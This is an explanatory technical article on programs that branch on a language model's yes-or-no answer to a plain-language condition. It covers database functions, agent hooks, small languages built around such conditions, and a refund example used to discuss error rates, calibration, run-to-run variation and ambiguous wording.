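# Software that branches on a language model's answer to a natural-language condition

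## What a natural-language condition is and where programs use one

A natural-language condition is a yes-or-no statement or question in ordinary language, such as "the customer is asking for a refund", that a program sends to a language model together with some data. The program then branches on the model's answer. Two large database products offer such conditions as built-in functions. Coding assistants, tools for building telephone agents and a handful of small programming languages also use them. These conditions let a program respond to what a text means and not only to the characters in it, but a programmer can no longer tell from the program alone what it will do.

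Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps. *AIOS Compiler* (2024), a paper about programming in plain English, lists the constructs that produce it: sequence (one step after another), selection (a choice between steps, depending on a condition) and iteration (repeating steps). A branch is a point where the program selects a path. Ordinarily, the condition that determines the path is a Boolean expression, which is either true or false, such as `amount > 50`. In Okta's *If/ElseIf*, a building block for office workflows, the user lists several true-or-false statements, and the first true one determines which branch runs.

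The programming language fixes the meaning of a condition like `amount > 50`, including what happens at exactly 50. The same amount gives the same answer tomorrow and on another machine, and anyone who reads code can work out which amounts will pass without running the program. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), a survey of how code helps language models, contrasts code, in which every line has a clear definition, with natural language, which is free-form and can be very ambiguous.

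A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces more text, a fragment at a time, from statistical patterns in the enormous body of writing on which its makers trained it. The text that goes in is the prompt, which is typically ordinary prose, as *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023) notes. Put a yes-or-no question into the prompt, and the model's answer can stand where the Boolean expression stood. The database researchers Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation*, write one such call as M(t, e), where M is the model, t a row of a table and e the sentence. Their "semantic filter" keeps every row for which M(t, e) = True. The same notation works outside databases:

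M(input, sentence) = true or false

The input may be a customer's message, a photograph or a file. The program receives the verdict, which can be missing if the call fails. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) uses a different name for nearly the same thing. It puts LLM(x, s), a model's prediction on input x under instruction s, inside a `switch` that sends x down one branch of a decision tree.

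Hou and colleagues describe each call as combining a general instruction about filtering, the sentence stating the condition, and the contents of the row. Within one query, only the row changes. But the outcome also depends on the wording of the instruction, the model, and the model's settings, and they call the outputs "inherently uncertain" with respect to all three. The letter M in the notation therefore covers several things that may not appear anywhere in the program's source.

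Unlike `amount > 50`, a condition such as "the customer is asking for a refund" has no fixed meaning. No specification defines whether "can I send this back?" counts as asking for a refund, and nothing in the program guarantees the same answer each time. The condition is easier to read than most code, and a manager who has never programmed can check that it tests for the right thing, but nobody can work out from the wording which messages will pass.

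### Why anyone accepts the trade

An ordinary condition can have a fixed meaning and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a programmer wants to detect refund requests and tests whether a message contains the word "refund". The test misses "I want my money back" and wrongly matches "thanks, the refund arrived on Monday". Adding keywords helps up to a point, but the programmer can't express "Is the customer asking for a refund?" as a rule over characters.

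People who build these features say they use a model because fixed rules can't express some conditions. Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, reserves the model for conditions that "cannot be expressed as deterministic comparisons". Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, presents its version as an alternative to rigid keywords and brittle rules in *AI_FILTER for filtering with natural language predicates (General availability)* (2026). Its example of moderation is fair, because people who post forbidden content can change their vocabulary faster than anyone can extend a list of keywords.

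Another argument is that a workflow can have too many cases to script. Intercom's *Fin Procedures*, a vendor's description of its own customer-service product, gives the example of a workflow that touches five systems with three possible states each. The workflow has 243 paths (3 to the fifth power), of which, by the same account, a scripted bot covers the main one and a few exceptions. This is a reason not to write out every path by hand, but a weaker reason to use natural-language conditions, because a model that returns yes or no at a branch doesn't change the number of branches. It lets each branch handle more of the different wordings customers use.

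An older alternative is to train a classifier, a small model for one question, on a few thousand messages that people have sorted by hand. With a natural-language condition, a team doesn't need to sort messages first and can change the question by editing a sentence. The team can also put the condition into service before anyone has measured how often it is right.

### Two places for the rule

A programmer can build the rule "if the customer is asking for a refund, open a refund case" in two ways. In the first, the model only decides whether the customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code opens the case if the answer is yes. In the second, the whole rule goes into the prompt, and the model both judges the message and opens the case, usually by calling a tool (a function the program makes available to it).

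*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent across 703 simulated customer-support conversations. The static agent received an entire procedure as if-then statements in a single prompt. The dynamic agent saw one step at a time, while code called the orchestrator picked the next step. A conversation scored zero if the agent skipped, added or misordered any tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of call parameters that the agent got right. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the static prompt and 0.717 with the orchestrator. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 with the orchestrator, higher than GPT-4o without it.

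With GPT-4o, the two designs scored almost the same (0.871 and 0.873) when the customer supplied every required detail and every tool worked. The static agent did much worse when a tool failed (0.511 against 0.857) or a required detail was missing (0.309 against 0.530), because it often carried on regardless. The models tested are of the GPT-4o generation, well behind current ones, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what a team would see today. The orchestrator's conditions were plain comparisons over tool results, such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`, and none used a model's verdict. The experiment therefore supports the combination of moving the branching into code and using a shorter prompt at each step, but it did not test how well a model answers a question on which code branches.

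Vendors differ on how much branching to leave to the model. PolyAI, a maker of voice assistants, tells developers to keep comparisons, conditionals and routing in Python and not to write "if x is 0 do A, else do B" into a prompt. Intercom makes plain-language instructions the default and recommends explicit IF/ELSE blocks only for major, mutually exclusive paths, leaving small variations to the model. An explicit block can hold a one-line Python expression, and Intercom supplies a prompt that non-programmers can use to have a language model write it. The model writes the expression while someone is building the procedure, and only Python evaluates it when a customer writes in, so it isn't a natural-language condition.

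Some products use more than one method to evaluate conditions. Telnyx, a telephony company, lets builders draw a conversation as steps connected by arrows, and an arrow can carry a condition for the model. In chat, a separate model call evaluates the condition after the reply. On a phone call, the model receives the condition as one of its tool choices in the same turn as it composes the reply, and the conversation follows the arrow if the model selects that tool. The condition can have the same wording in both, but on the phone the only evidence of the model's judgement is whether it selected the tool.

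That difference affects any work on reliability. When code does the branching, the model returns a verdict at a definite point, so engineers can log it, compare it with a person's verdict, and count the errors. When the rule is in the prompt, they can only see what the agent did and guess which judgement led to it. The term "natural-language condition" is best kept for the design in which code does the branching.

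### Where such conditions are in use

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has probably given them their widest commercial use. A query's `WHERE` clause keeps the rows for which a Boolean expression is true, so a function that returns true or false fits in without further machinery. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has one, described in Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function*. Applied to a table of support messages it would look like this:

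```
SELECT * FROM messages
WHERE AI.IF(('The customer is asking for a refund: ', body));
```

The input can also include images. Google Cloud's examples include selecting pet-product images that contain a ball, and matching a table of products to a table of photographs by asking, for each pair, whether the photograph shows the product. If the query doesn't name a model, BigQuery chooses one to balance cost and quality, and it restructures the prompt automatically. Users can add a few example inputs with the expected answers to show where the threshold lies for a word like "emotional". Google recommends at most five.

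Snowflake made its counterpart, AI_FILTER, generally available on January 22, 2026. Its suggested uses include finding reviews by customers "frustrated with delivery delays" and sales calls that hint at a lost client. *Cortex AISQL*, a paper by Snowflake engineers (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025), represents the condition as a function φ that maps each row to 0 or 1. It reports that nearly 40% of the queries customers ran with Snowflake's AI functions between July and September 2025 involved more than one table. Naively matching a table of M rows against one of N rows takes M × N model calls, so two tables of a thousand rows each need a million calls.

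Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, also use natural-language conditions as checkpoints. In Claude Code, a hook is a check that runs at a set moment, such as before the agent executes a command. Most hooks are shell scripts, and Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes one that blocks edits to any file whose path contains `.env`. A prompt hook is for decisions "that require judgment rather than deterministic rules". It sends a sentence and the details of the event to a model that only has to return `"ok": true` or `"ok": false`, and ordinary software then allows or stops the action. One example runs whenever the agent is about to finish and checks whether all the tasks are complete. If the model returns false, the agent keeps working.

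People who don't program can also use natural-language conditions. In the Shortcuts app on Apple devices, a user can loop over the day's notes, ask a model of each one, "Is this note related to developing features for the Shortcuts app?", and file the note if the answer is yes. Apple's *Develop for Shortcuts and Spotlight with App Intents* (2025) explains that the system makes the model return only yes or no because an If action expects a Boolean.

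Retell AI, whose tool builds conversational agents, labels the two kinds of condition "equation" and "prompt". An equation compares variables without using a model, while a prompt condition, such as "User claims to be over 18", goes to the model. Retell AI checks the equations first, from top to bottom, and uses the first one that is true. If none is true, the model receives all the prompt conditions together and picks the single best match or none. This differs from M(input, sentence) because whether one condition fires can depend on which other conditions are present. Adding an arrow for cancellations, for example, may change what happens to messages about booking.

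### Languages with the model built in

A few languages make the model part of the syntax. In Pel, which *Pel, A Programming Language for Orchestrating AI Agents* (2025) introduces, a `case` statement tries conditions in order, and any condition that is a plain string, such as "is a premium member", goes to a model together with the value under test. SPL, short for Structured Prompt Language, dates from July 2026 and takes its style from SQL. Its branching statement is `EVALUATE`. Under its grammar, a program that sorts messages could read:

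```
EVALUATE @message
  WHEN = 'STOP' THEN
    @route := 'unsubscribe'
  WHEN 'the customer is asking for a refund' THEN
    @route := 'refunds'
  ELSE
    @route := 'general'
END
```

The two `WHEN` lines look alike but work differently. An equals sign before the text tells the program to check whether the message is exactly STOP, while a quoted sentence on its own goes to a model. None of the tests in the branching example that Gong prints involve a model; they are a search for a substring and a comparison with the word "satisfactory". The programmer doesn't mark which branches need the model, because the parser (the part of the software that analyses the source text) infers this from the syntax. Gong presents this as a convenience, but it also means that if a programmer forgets an equals sign, the program is still valid and uses a model's judgment where the programmer intended an exact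 comparison.

Loops work the same way. In slightly shortened form, Gong's example is:

```
WHILE 'explanation is incomplete or unclear' DO
  GENERATE refine(@explanation) INTO @explanation
END
```

Before each pass, the system gathers the current values of all the program's variables, not only `@explanation`, and asks the model whether the sentence still holds. Because the model might keep answering yes forever, Gong limits the loop to five passes by default. Claude Code similarly overrides its end-of-task hooks after they block eight times in a row with no tool call in between. When an ordinary `while` loop runs to its end, the programmer knows that its condition is false, but this loop can end either because the model judged the explanation complete or because the passes ran out, so the code that follows has to handle both cases.

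### A refund program, and how to count its errors

Most of the difficulties with these conditions show up in one small program. A shop's support software pays a refund automatically if the customer is asking for a refund, the item arrived damaged, and the amount is at most 50 dollars. It sends every other message to a member of staff.

```
if amount <= 50
   and M(message, "the customer is asking for a refund")
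   and M(message, "the item arrived damaged"):
       pay_refund()
else:
       send_to_staff()
```

The program reads the amount from the order database and checks it with an ordinary comparison. The other two conditions need the model. The example is realistic, since Intercom lists refund eligibility checks among the jobs its customers automate.

To find out how well the model judges the first of its conditions, the shop needs a labelled set of messages for which people have recorded the answer they expect. Suppose the set has 1,000 messages, of which 100 really ask for a refund, and the model answers as follows.

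| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a refund | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not ask | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (called recall in search and database research) is the share of real refund requests that the model marked "true", 95 of 100 or 95%. Specificity is the share of other messages that it marked "false", 873 of 900 or 97%. Precision is the share of messages marked "true" that are real refund requests. It is only 78%, or 95 of 122, because the model also marked 27 other messages "true".

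Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Requests are rare here, so a small error rate on the large group of other messages yields a pile of false alarms that is sizeable next to the 95 hits. Write p for the share of messages that ask for a refund:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p at 10%, this gives the 78% precision. If half of all messages asked for a refund, the same model and sentence would reach 97%, and if one in a hundred did, about 24%. A precision figure from one shop is therefore nearly useless for another, while sensitivity and specificity carry over somewhat better if the messages are of a similar kind. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96.8% in the table. This makes the condition look better than it is, since a program that always answered "false" would score 90%.

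In the refund program, the two kinds of error also have different consequences. A wrong "true" on the first condition does not trigger a payment by itself, because the message must still pass the damage condition and the 50-dollar limit. A wrong "false" on either of the model's conditions stops the payment. If both conditions had a sensitivity of 95% and their errors were unrelated, the program would automatically pay only about 90% of the cases that deserve it (0.95 × 0.95). The errors may well be related, though, because a model reads the same message for both conditions, and an unclear message can cause errors on both.

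## How a model's answer becomes true or false, and why it can vary between runs

The refund program calls `M(message, "the customer is asking for a refund")` and gets back true or false. Software first builds a prompt from the call. The model then scores every fragment of text that could come next, a selection rule picks one, and a parser converts it to true or false. The same message can get different results on different days even if nobody has changed the condition, the model or the settings.

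### From sentence to verdict

Suppose a customer writes, "The mug came in two pieces. Can I send it back?" The software joins the message and the condition into one prompt, perhaps this one:

```
Message: The mug came in two pieces. Can I send it back?
Statement: the customer is asking for a refund
Is the statement true of the message? Reply yes or no.
Answer:
```

The programmer wrote only the words after "Statement". The vendor's function supplies the rest of the prompt and may rearrange it. Layout alone can change a verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked eight models which of two answers was better, presenting the same text in three layouts. About 5% of the verdicts changed with the layout.

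The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The software then chooses a token. It can draw one at random according to these probabilities, after dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one gives the others more of a chance. At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

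The model's output is still text, and a parser has to find a verdict in it. According to *this-that-model-1.0*, a model asked to choose one of two options may put the option inside a sentence, refuse, wrap the answer in formatting marks, pick a plausible word that isn't on the list, or return nothing because it used up its output limit on reasoning. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not parse, so the main study forced the output format. To force a format, software typically rules out any token that would break it and uses the model's scores to choose among the rest. The program then gets a well-formed verdict even when the right answer would have been that the model can't read the language of the message.

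### Reading a probability instead of a word

A program can also skip the word and use the scores. If only "yes" and "no" count, the softmax formula shrinks to

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no))

so the probability depends only on how far "yes" leads "no". The program compares it with a threshold. A threshold of 50% gives the same verdict as picking the higher score. The shop might ask for more before it pays out:

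```
if p_yes(message, "the item arrived damaged") >= 0.9
```

Raising the threshold makes wrong payments rarer but sends more deserving customers to the staff queue, so specificity on the labelled set rises and sensitivity falls. Because "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens, the software has to add up their probabilities or steer the model towards a single form. *GLiDE* (2026) steers the model by giving each option a letter and ending the prompt with "Answer: (", which makes a letter the natural next token. In its example of a damaged parcel, the desired output is a probability of 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking the customer for more information.

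Since autumn 2026, a class of products has offered this directly. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines a typed decision model as one that takes a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer but no text. The calling code is supposed to apply its own threshold. For questions with two options, the interface in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) returns only the probability of "yes". Some of these models are ordinary language models, and the software reads their token scores. Others, according to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), insert a marker for each option into the input and compute a score at each marker.

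A threshold of 0.9 is only meaningful if the model is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90%. Engineers call such a model calibrated, and many models are not. On one set of questions, Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision model Solar Decide reported 90% confidence on average but was right in 67% of cases. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a common repair, which is to divide all the scores by a number fitted on examples with known answers. This never changes which option scores highest, but it can change a verdict at any threshold other than 50%. If the fitted number is 2, a "yes" at 90% becomes a "yes" at 75%, and the shop's damage condition changes from true to false.

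Often the program can't see the scores. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, notes that many providers of leading models no longer reveal token probabilities, partly because outsiders can use them to copy a model. A program that calls such a service gets only the word, so it can't tell a "yes" with a probability of 51% from one with a probability of 99%.

### When the model writes before it answers

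A reasoning model writes working text before giving its answer. According to *GLiDE*, this improves accuracy but multiplies the computation, because every token of working text needs another pass through the network. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses reasoning only when needed. It reads the scores of the option letters straight after the prompt, and if the result is too uncertain, it has the model generate working text and then reads the scores again.

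The number means something different after the thinking. Write r for one possible working text. The model's overall chance of answering "yes" is an average over all the texts it might have written:

P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes given r)

A single run contains only one reasoning text r. If r ends with "so the customer wants the money back", the probability that "yes" comes next will probably be close to 1, even if the model would have reached "no" in four runs out of ten. A high probability at that point mostly shows that the answer fits the text before it. *ThinkJev* reports calibrated probabilities in both modes, so the number can still be useful, but a threshold tuned on direct answers may not suit answers that follow reasoning.

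### Testing the condition and choosing the action

So far the model has only had to say yes or no. When the whole rule goes into the prompt, a single answer has to reflect both a test of the condition and a choice of action. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, looked inside three small open models to see whether these are separate steps. Their rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. They built four versions of each prompt:

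| Rule | Number | Condition | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog if greater than 5, otherwise cat | 7 | True | Dog |
| Dog if greater than 5, otherwise cat | 3 | False | Cat |
| Cat if greater than 5, otherwise dog | 7 | True | Cat |
| Cat if greater than 5, otherwise dog | 3 | False | Dog |

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the model on the prompt in the top row, replaced the numbers at one layer with those from another row's run, and checked whether the answer changed from "dog" to "cat". In the third row, the condition is still true but the correct word is different. If the answer stays "dog" when that row's numbers are swapped in, the layer holds the truth of the condition and not the word.

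In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, numbers from a run where the condition was false changed the answer almost every time around layers 20 to 22, while numbers from the third row never did. From layer 23 on, the word determined the answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a layer that carried the condition by itself in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. For the choice of action, they found a direction in the model's numbers that swapped "dog" and "cat" perfectly but had practically no effect on "fox" and "owl". The models therefore seem to have a reusable step for testing the condition but no equally general step for choosing the action.

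The evidence for realistic rules is limited. The paper lists rules from deployed prompts, including one that sends users who mention a refund to billing, but the experiments did not use that rule. One check replaced the animals with "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", and Gemma-3-4B answered with 98.4% accuracy. Another used two-token answers, such as "snow leopard", and accuracy was 96.4%, with 168 cases left for analysis after filtering. Both checks still asked whether a number was greater than 5. The filtering removed every case in which the model got any of the four prompts wrong, so the finding describes how these models work when they succeed. An engineer can't use it to identify which step caused a particular failure.

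Even so, it suggests that when a prompt contains the whole rule, the model can misclassify the message, or classify it correctly and then produce the wrong action. If code does the branching, only the first error remains.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.10 and "no" a score of 2.05 for the message about the mug. The difference of 0.05 makes "yes" 51% likely. If the software samples the answer at temperature 1, it will return "no" nearly half the time.

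Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeatedly asked two older OpenAI models which of two good answers was better. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. At temperature zero, the share was 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a preference for whichever came first may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Three of the seven general-purpose models that Lukassen and colleagues tested don't let users set the temperature.

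Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still change. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

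A model computes its scores through an enormous number of such additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts and carries out in parallel. How it splits them depends on the size of the job. To save money, services process requests from many customers together in a batch, so the shop's message may run alone at night and with thirty others at noon. The larger job at noon changes the split, and therefore the rounding. "Yes" now scores 2.07 and "no" scores 2.08, so the answer changes to "no".

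The arithmetic gives the same result when the batch is the same, though the variation looks random to the shop. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model twice on the same texts, each text by itself, and the top-scoring token never changed. When they put the same texts into batches of 32, it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, but only 4.4% of the positions with a gap that small changed.

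The number format has a large effect. That test used float16, a 16-bit format. Bfloat16, which is common in commercial use, also has 16 bits but uses fewer of them for precision, and its disturbances were eight times as large. In a comparison of formats on one GPU, the researchers counted 45 flips with float16, 320 with bfloat16 and none with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, 99.9% of the changes in the lead were within 0.375, and a lead of that size corresponds to a 59% probability of "yes". A rounding difference could therefore flip that model's verdict when the probability of "yes" is between about 41% and 59%. The model has only half a billion parameters, so this range is at best a rough guide to larger models.

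In the same tests, batching had no effect on the scores for texts of exactly 512 tokens at any batch size tried, but for texts of 384 tokens it changed the scores at about half of the positions in batches of 8 or 16. A team that tests only at a length like 512 tokens may therefore wrongly conclude that its condition is repeatable.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves, running four open models 50 times per prompt on four kinds of GPU. The scores wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula, in which the same shift in the scores has less and less effect as one option pulls away:

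| Lead of "yes" over "no" | Probability of "yes" | Probability if the lead shrinks by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 1.00 | 73.1% | 71.1% |
| 2.20 | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| 4.60 | 99.0% | 98.9% |

At a threshold of 50%, only the result for the top row changes. At a threshold of 90%, the result for the third row is the one that could change, even though "yes" is by far the more likely answer. Messages close to the program's threshold are the most likely to get different results, so moving the threshold changes which messages are affected.

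### How often verdicts flip

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (*MarginGate*, May 2026) compared five open models running in batches with a reference run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch. The chosen token differed on 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. This per-token rate doesn't translate directly into a rate per verdict. A one-word verdict is a single step, and its risk of differing depends on how many messages produce near-even scores, which vague wording makes more common. A reasoning model goes through hundreds of steps, and once one token differs, all the text after it can differ too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a set of school maths problems one at a time and in batches of 32, and found that 53.8% of answers, averaging about 119 tokens, differed somewhere in the text, though many may still have reached the same result.

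Researchers have counted changed verdicts mostly for models that grade other models' output. Ayyagari held the model version fixed, set the temperature to zero, forced the output format and ran every comparison ten times. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of verdicts changed between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to 9.7%, so one model's rate can't be used to predict another's, even within the same company. The changes were concentrated in a minority of close cases. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and the study did not establish that batching caused the changes.

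*Jagged Judges* tested something closer to a natural-language condition than choosing between two answers, because half of its tasks asked for a two-way verdict such as safe or unsafe. Across nine leading models, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed under conditions that should make no difference. That figure averages the results of repeating the prompt unchanged, adding a random string to the instructions, and swapping the order of two arguments. It also covers ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose items likely to leave models unsure. A shop whose customers mostly write plainly should see fewer changed verdicts.

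When Lukassen and colleagues sent each model the same set of prompts twice, six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, while the five general-purpose models from 2026 repeated between 91% and 98%. Those five wrote an explanation before each verdict, which gave their two runs many more chances to diverge.

### Remedies and what they cost

One approach is to change how the model's arithmetic is done. Engineers can write the GPU's low-level routines, known as kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, these batch-invariant kernels roughly halve the speed. Switching to 32-bit numbers, which eliminated flips in their test, takes about twice the memory and computation. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use either method, and customers of a hosted service usually have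 no say.

Chu and colleagues run the model in the fast way and check only the steps where the top token's lead over the runner-up falls below a set margin. A slower, deterministic calculation repeats each of those steps and overrides the token if the two results disagree. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, this made every tested output repeatable while checking 18.6% of steps. It added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for an earlier method that checks every step. But one reasoning model had so many narrow leads that the method checked half of all steps and added 84.5%, more than the 72% that checking every step would have added.

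When the verdict is one word, a program with access to its probability can apply the same idea without changing the server. It treats any probability within a few points of the threshold as unclear and sends the message to a person.

Caching takes even less computation. The program stores each verdict with the exact prompt, model version and settings, and reuses it when all of them match. A customer who resubmits an identical form then gets the same result. But even one extra space makes the prompt new, and if the first verdict was nearly random, the program keeps returning it for that prompt. Caching can also make a model seem more repeatable than it is. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, avoided commercial services partly because an undisclosed cache would have distorted their results.

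The last remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. If each call is right with probability 0.7 and the calls are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

so five calls lift 70% to 84%, at five times the price. The gain shrinks quickly for close cases. With a "yes" probability of 51%, five votes come out "yes" 52% of the time, and it would take roughly 6,800 votes to get a "yes" majority with 95% certainty. In Yagubyan's data, which included many easy cases, 11 votes were enough on average to match the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability. Voting needs some randomness to work with, since at temperature zero most of the five calls will simply repeat one another. And if the program can read the probability of "yes" from the scores of a one-word answer, it already has the number that the share of votes at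 temperature 1 would approach.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the votes are independent. A model can be right 70% of the time because its answer to each message varies between runs, or because it always gets the same 70% of messages right and the rest wrong. In the second case, accuracy stays at 70% whether the software takes five votes or five hundred.

### Repeatable and wrong

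Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against trying to make models repeatable, because a language model computes a spread of possible answers and forcing out a single one hides how uncertain it was. This goes too far for a refund program, which needs one verdict per message and whose customers have good reason to expect the same answer twice. But the warning is fair when it comes to testing, because a condition with a 51% probability of "yes" looks like a solid "yes" to someone who runs it ten times at temperature zero on a lightly loaded server.

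Pinhanez and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer repeatedly. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% of the questions and consistently wrong on 18%. The smaller Llama-3-8B-instruct was consistently wrong on 7% of questions at temperature 1 and on 22% at 0.3, although its average accuracy was nearly the same (62% and 65%). Lowering the temperature mostly turned occasional errors into consistent ones. Current models get more of these questions right than these older ones did, but a low temperature will also make their remaining errors more consistent.

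The typed decision models from October 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues studied show the same gap. When the researchers rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and even confident verdicts flipped. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. A refund condition with a similar weakness would consistently turn down angry customers, and resubmitting their messages would produce the same verdict.

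## What the wording of a condition leaves open

Programmers usually judge whether code is correct by comparing it with a specification, an agreed description of what the program should do. A natural-language condition often has no separate specification. The sentence "the item arrived damaged" is the code, since the program acts on it, and it is usually also the only specification, since nobody has written down anything more exact. If the model answers "true" when a mug is intact but its gift box is crushed, the shop can't tell from the sentence whether the model misread the message or took the condition in one of the ways the words allow.

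A better model will misread fewer messages. It can't look up whether a crushed box counts, because the shop has never decided.

### What a sentence can leave undecided

Some words have borderline cases. "The customer is angry" fits a message in capital letters that threatens a lawsuit and doesn't fit a thank-you note, but fluent speakers will disagree about "I'm rather disappointed, to be honest". Similarly, "damaged" covers a smashed mug but may or may not cover a hairline scratch under the base.

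Other conditions name something that comes in degrees but don't say how much of it is enough. "The delivery was late" could mean by an hour or by a week. The shop can fix that condition by adding a number, but it can't do the same for "angry". Phrases such as "relates to" and "involves" are harder to fix, because almost any two things relate to each other somehow. Adding "at all" makes the threshold explicit but sets it so low that nearly everything passes.

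A sentence can also have more than one structure. In "the customer wants a refund or a replacement for a damaged item", the phrase "for a damaged item" may apply only to the replacement or also to the refund. If a customer wants a refund for an undamaged item, the condition is true on the first reading and false on the second. In code, brackets and precedence rules remove this ambiguity. Even "the item arrived damaged" is ambiguous when an order contains three items and one of them is broken.

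Whoever writes the condition also leaves some facts unstated because everyone in the shop knows them. "The jeans have holes at both knees" reports damage, unless the shop sells ripped jeans. The model receives the message and the condition, but not the catalogue. It can't inspect the parcel either, so it can judge only whether the customer describes an item that arrived damaged.

The last kind of gap appears only when a case arises that the author never imagined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed it in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule-makers were thinking of cars and wanted quiet, but a child might bring an electric toy car. A dictionary won't settle that case, and neither will asking what the rule-makers intended, because they never weighed a child's fun against the quiet of the park. Hart called this feature of rules open texture.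 However carefully people choose general words, the words will not settle every case, and whoever decides about the toy car is making a choice that makes the rule a little more definite.

In 1958, the American critic Lon Fuller attacked an earlier version of Hart's example. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller concluded that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. A one-line condition rarely includes its purpose.

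The shop wrote its condition with mugs in mind, so the wording doesn't settle what should happen when the shop starts selling houseplants and a customer reports that a fern arrived with three yellow leaves. A clerk handling the first such complaint would probably ask someone. The model instead returns true or false, just as it does for a mug, and the software pays out or doesn't based on that answer, so the shop acquires a policy on ferns without anyone noticing.

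### Three wordings of one condition

A competent programmer could write any of these sentences for the damage check:

```
A: "the item arrived damaged"
B: "the customer says the item was broken when they opened the parcel"
C: "the item or its packaging had visible damage on delivery"
```

They agree on most messages about broken dishes. The table lists some other messages with the answer a careful reader would reach, or "open" where careful readers could disagree.

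| Message | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug came in two pieces." | True | True | True |
| "The mug is fine, but the gift box arrived crushed." | Open | False | True |
| "The kettle looked perfect when I unpacked it but has never switched on." | Open | True | False |
| "There was a scratch on the base when I unpacked it." | Open | False | True |
| "The handle came off the third time I washed it." | Open | False | False |

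B and C give the same result for only two of the five messages. Under B, the program would pay for the dead kettle and send the scratched mug to staff, while under C it would do the reverse. A leaves four messages open, but the model still returns true or false for each of them. To do that it has to choose one reading, and the verdict doesn't show the program that another was possible.

How many verdicts change when someone rewords a condition depends on how many messages have a "yes" probability near 50%. Suppose a new wording lowers the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 0.4 for every message. Under the formula that converts scores to probabilities, only messages that had a "yes" probability between 50% and 60% change to "no". Rounding differences change some verdicts in each direction and roughly cancel out in the total, but a rewording can push them all in the same direction, so the shop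 may pay noticeably more or fewer refunds after an edit that seemed only to tidy the wording.

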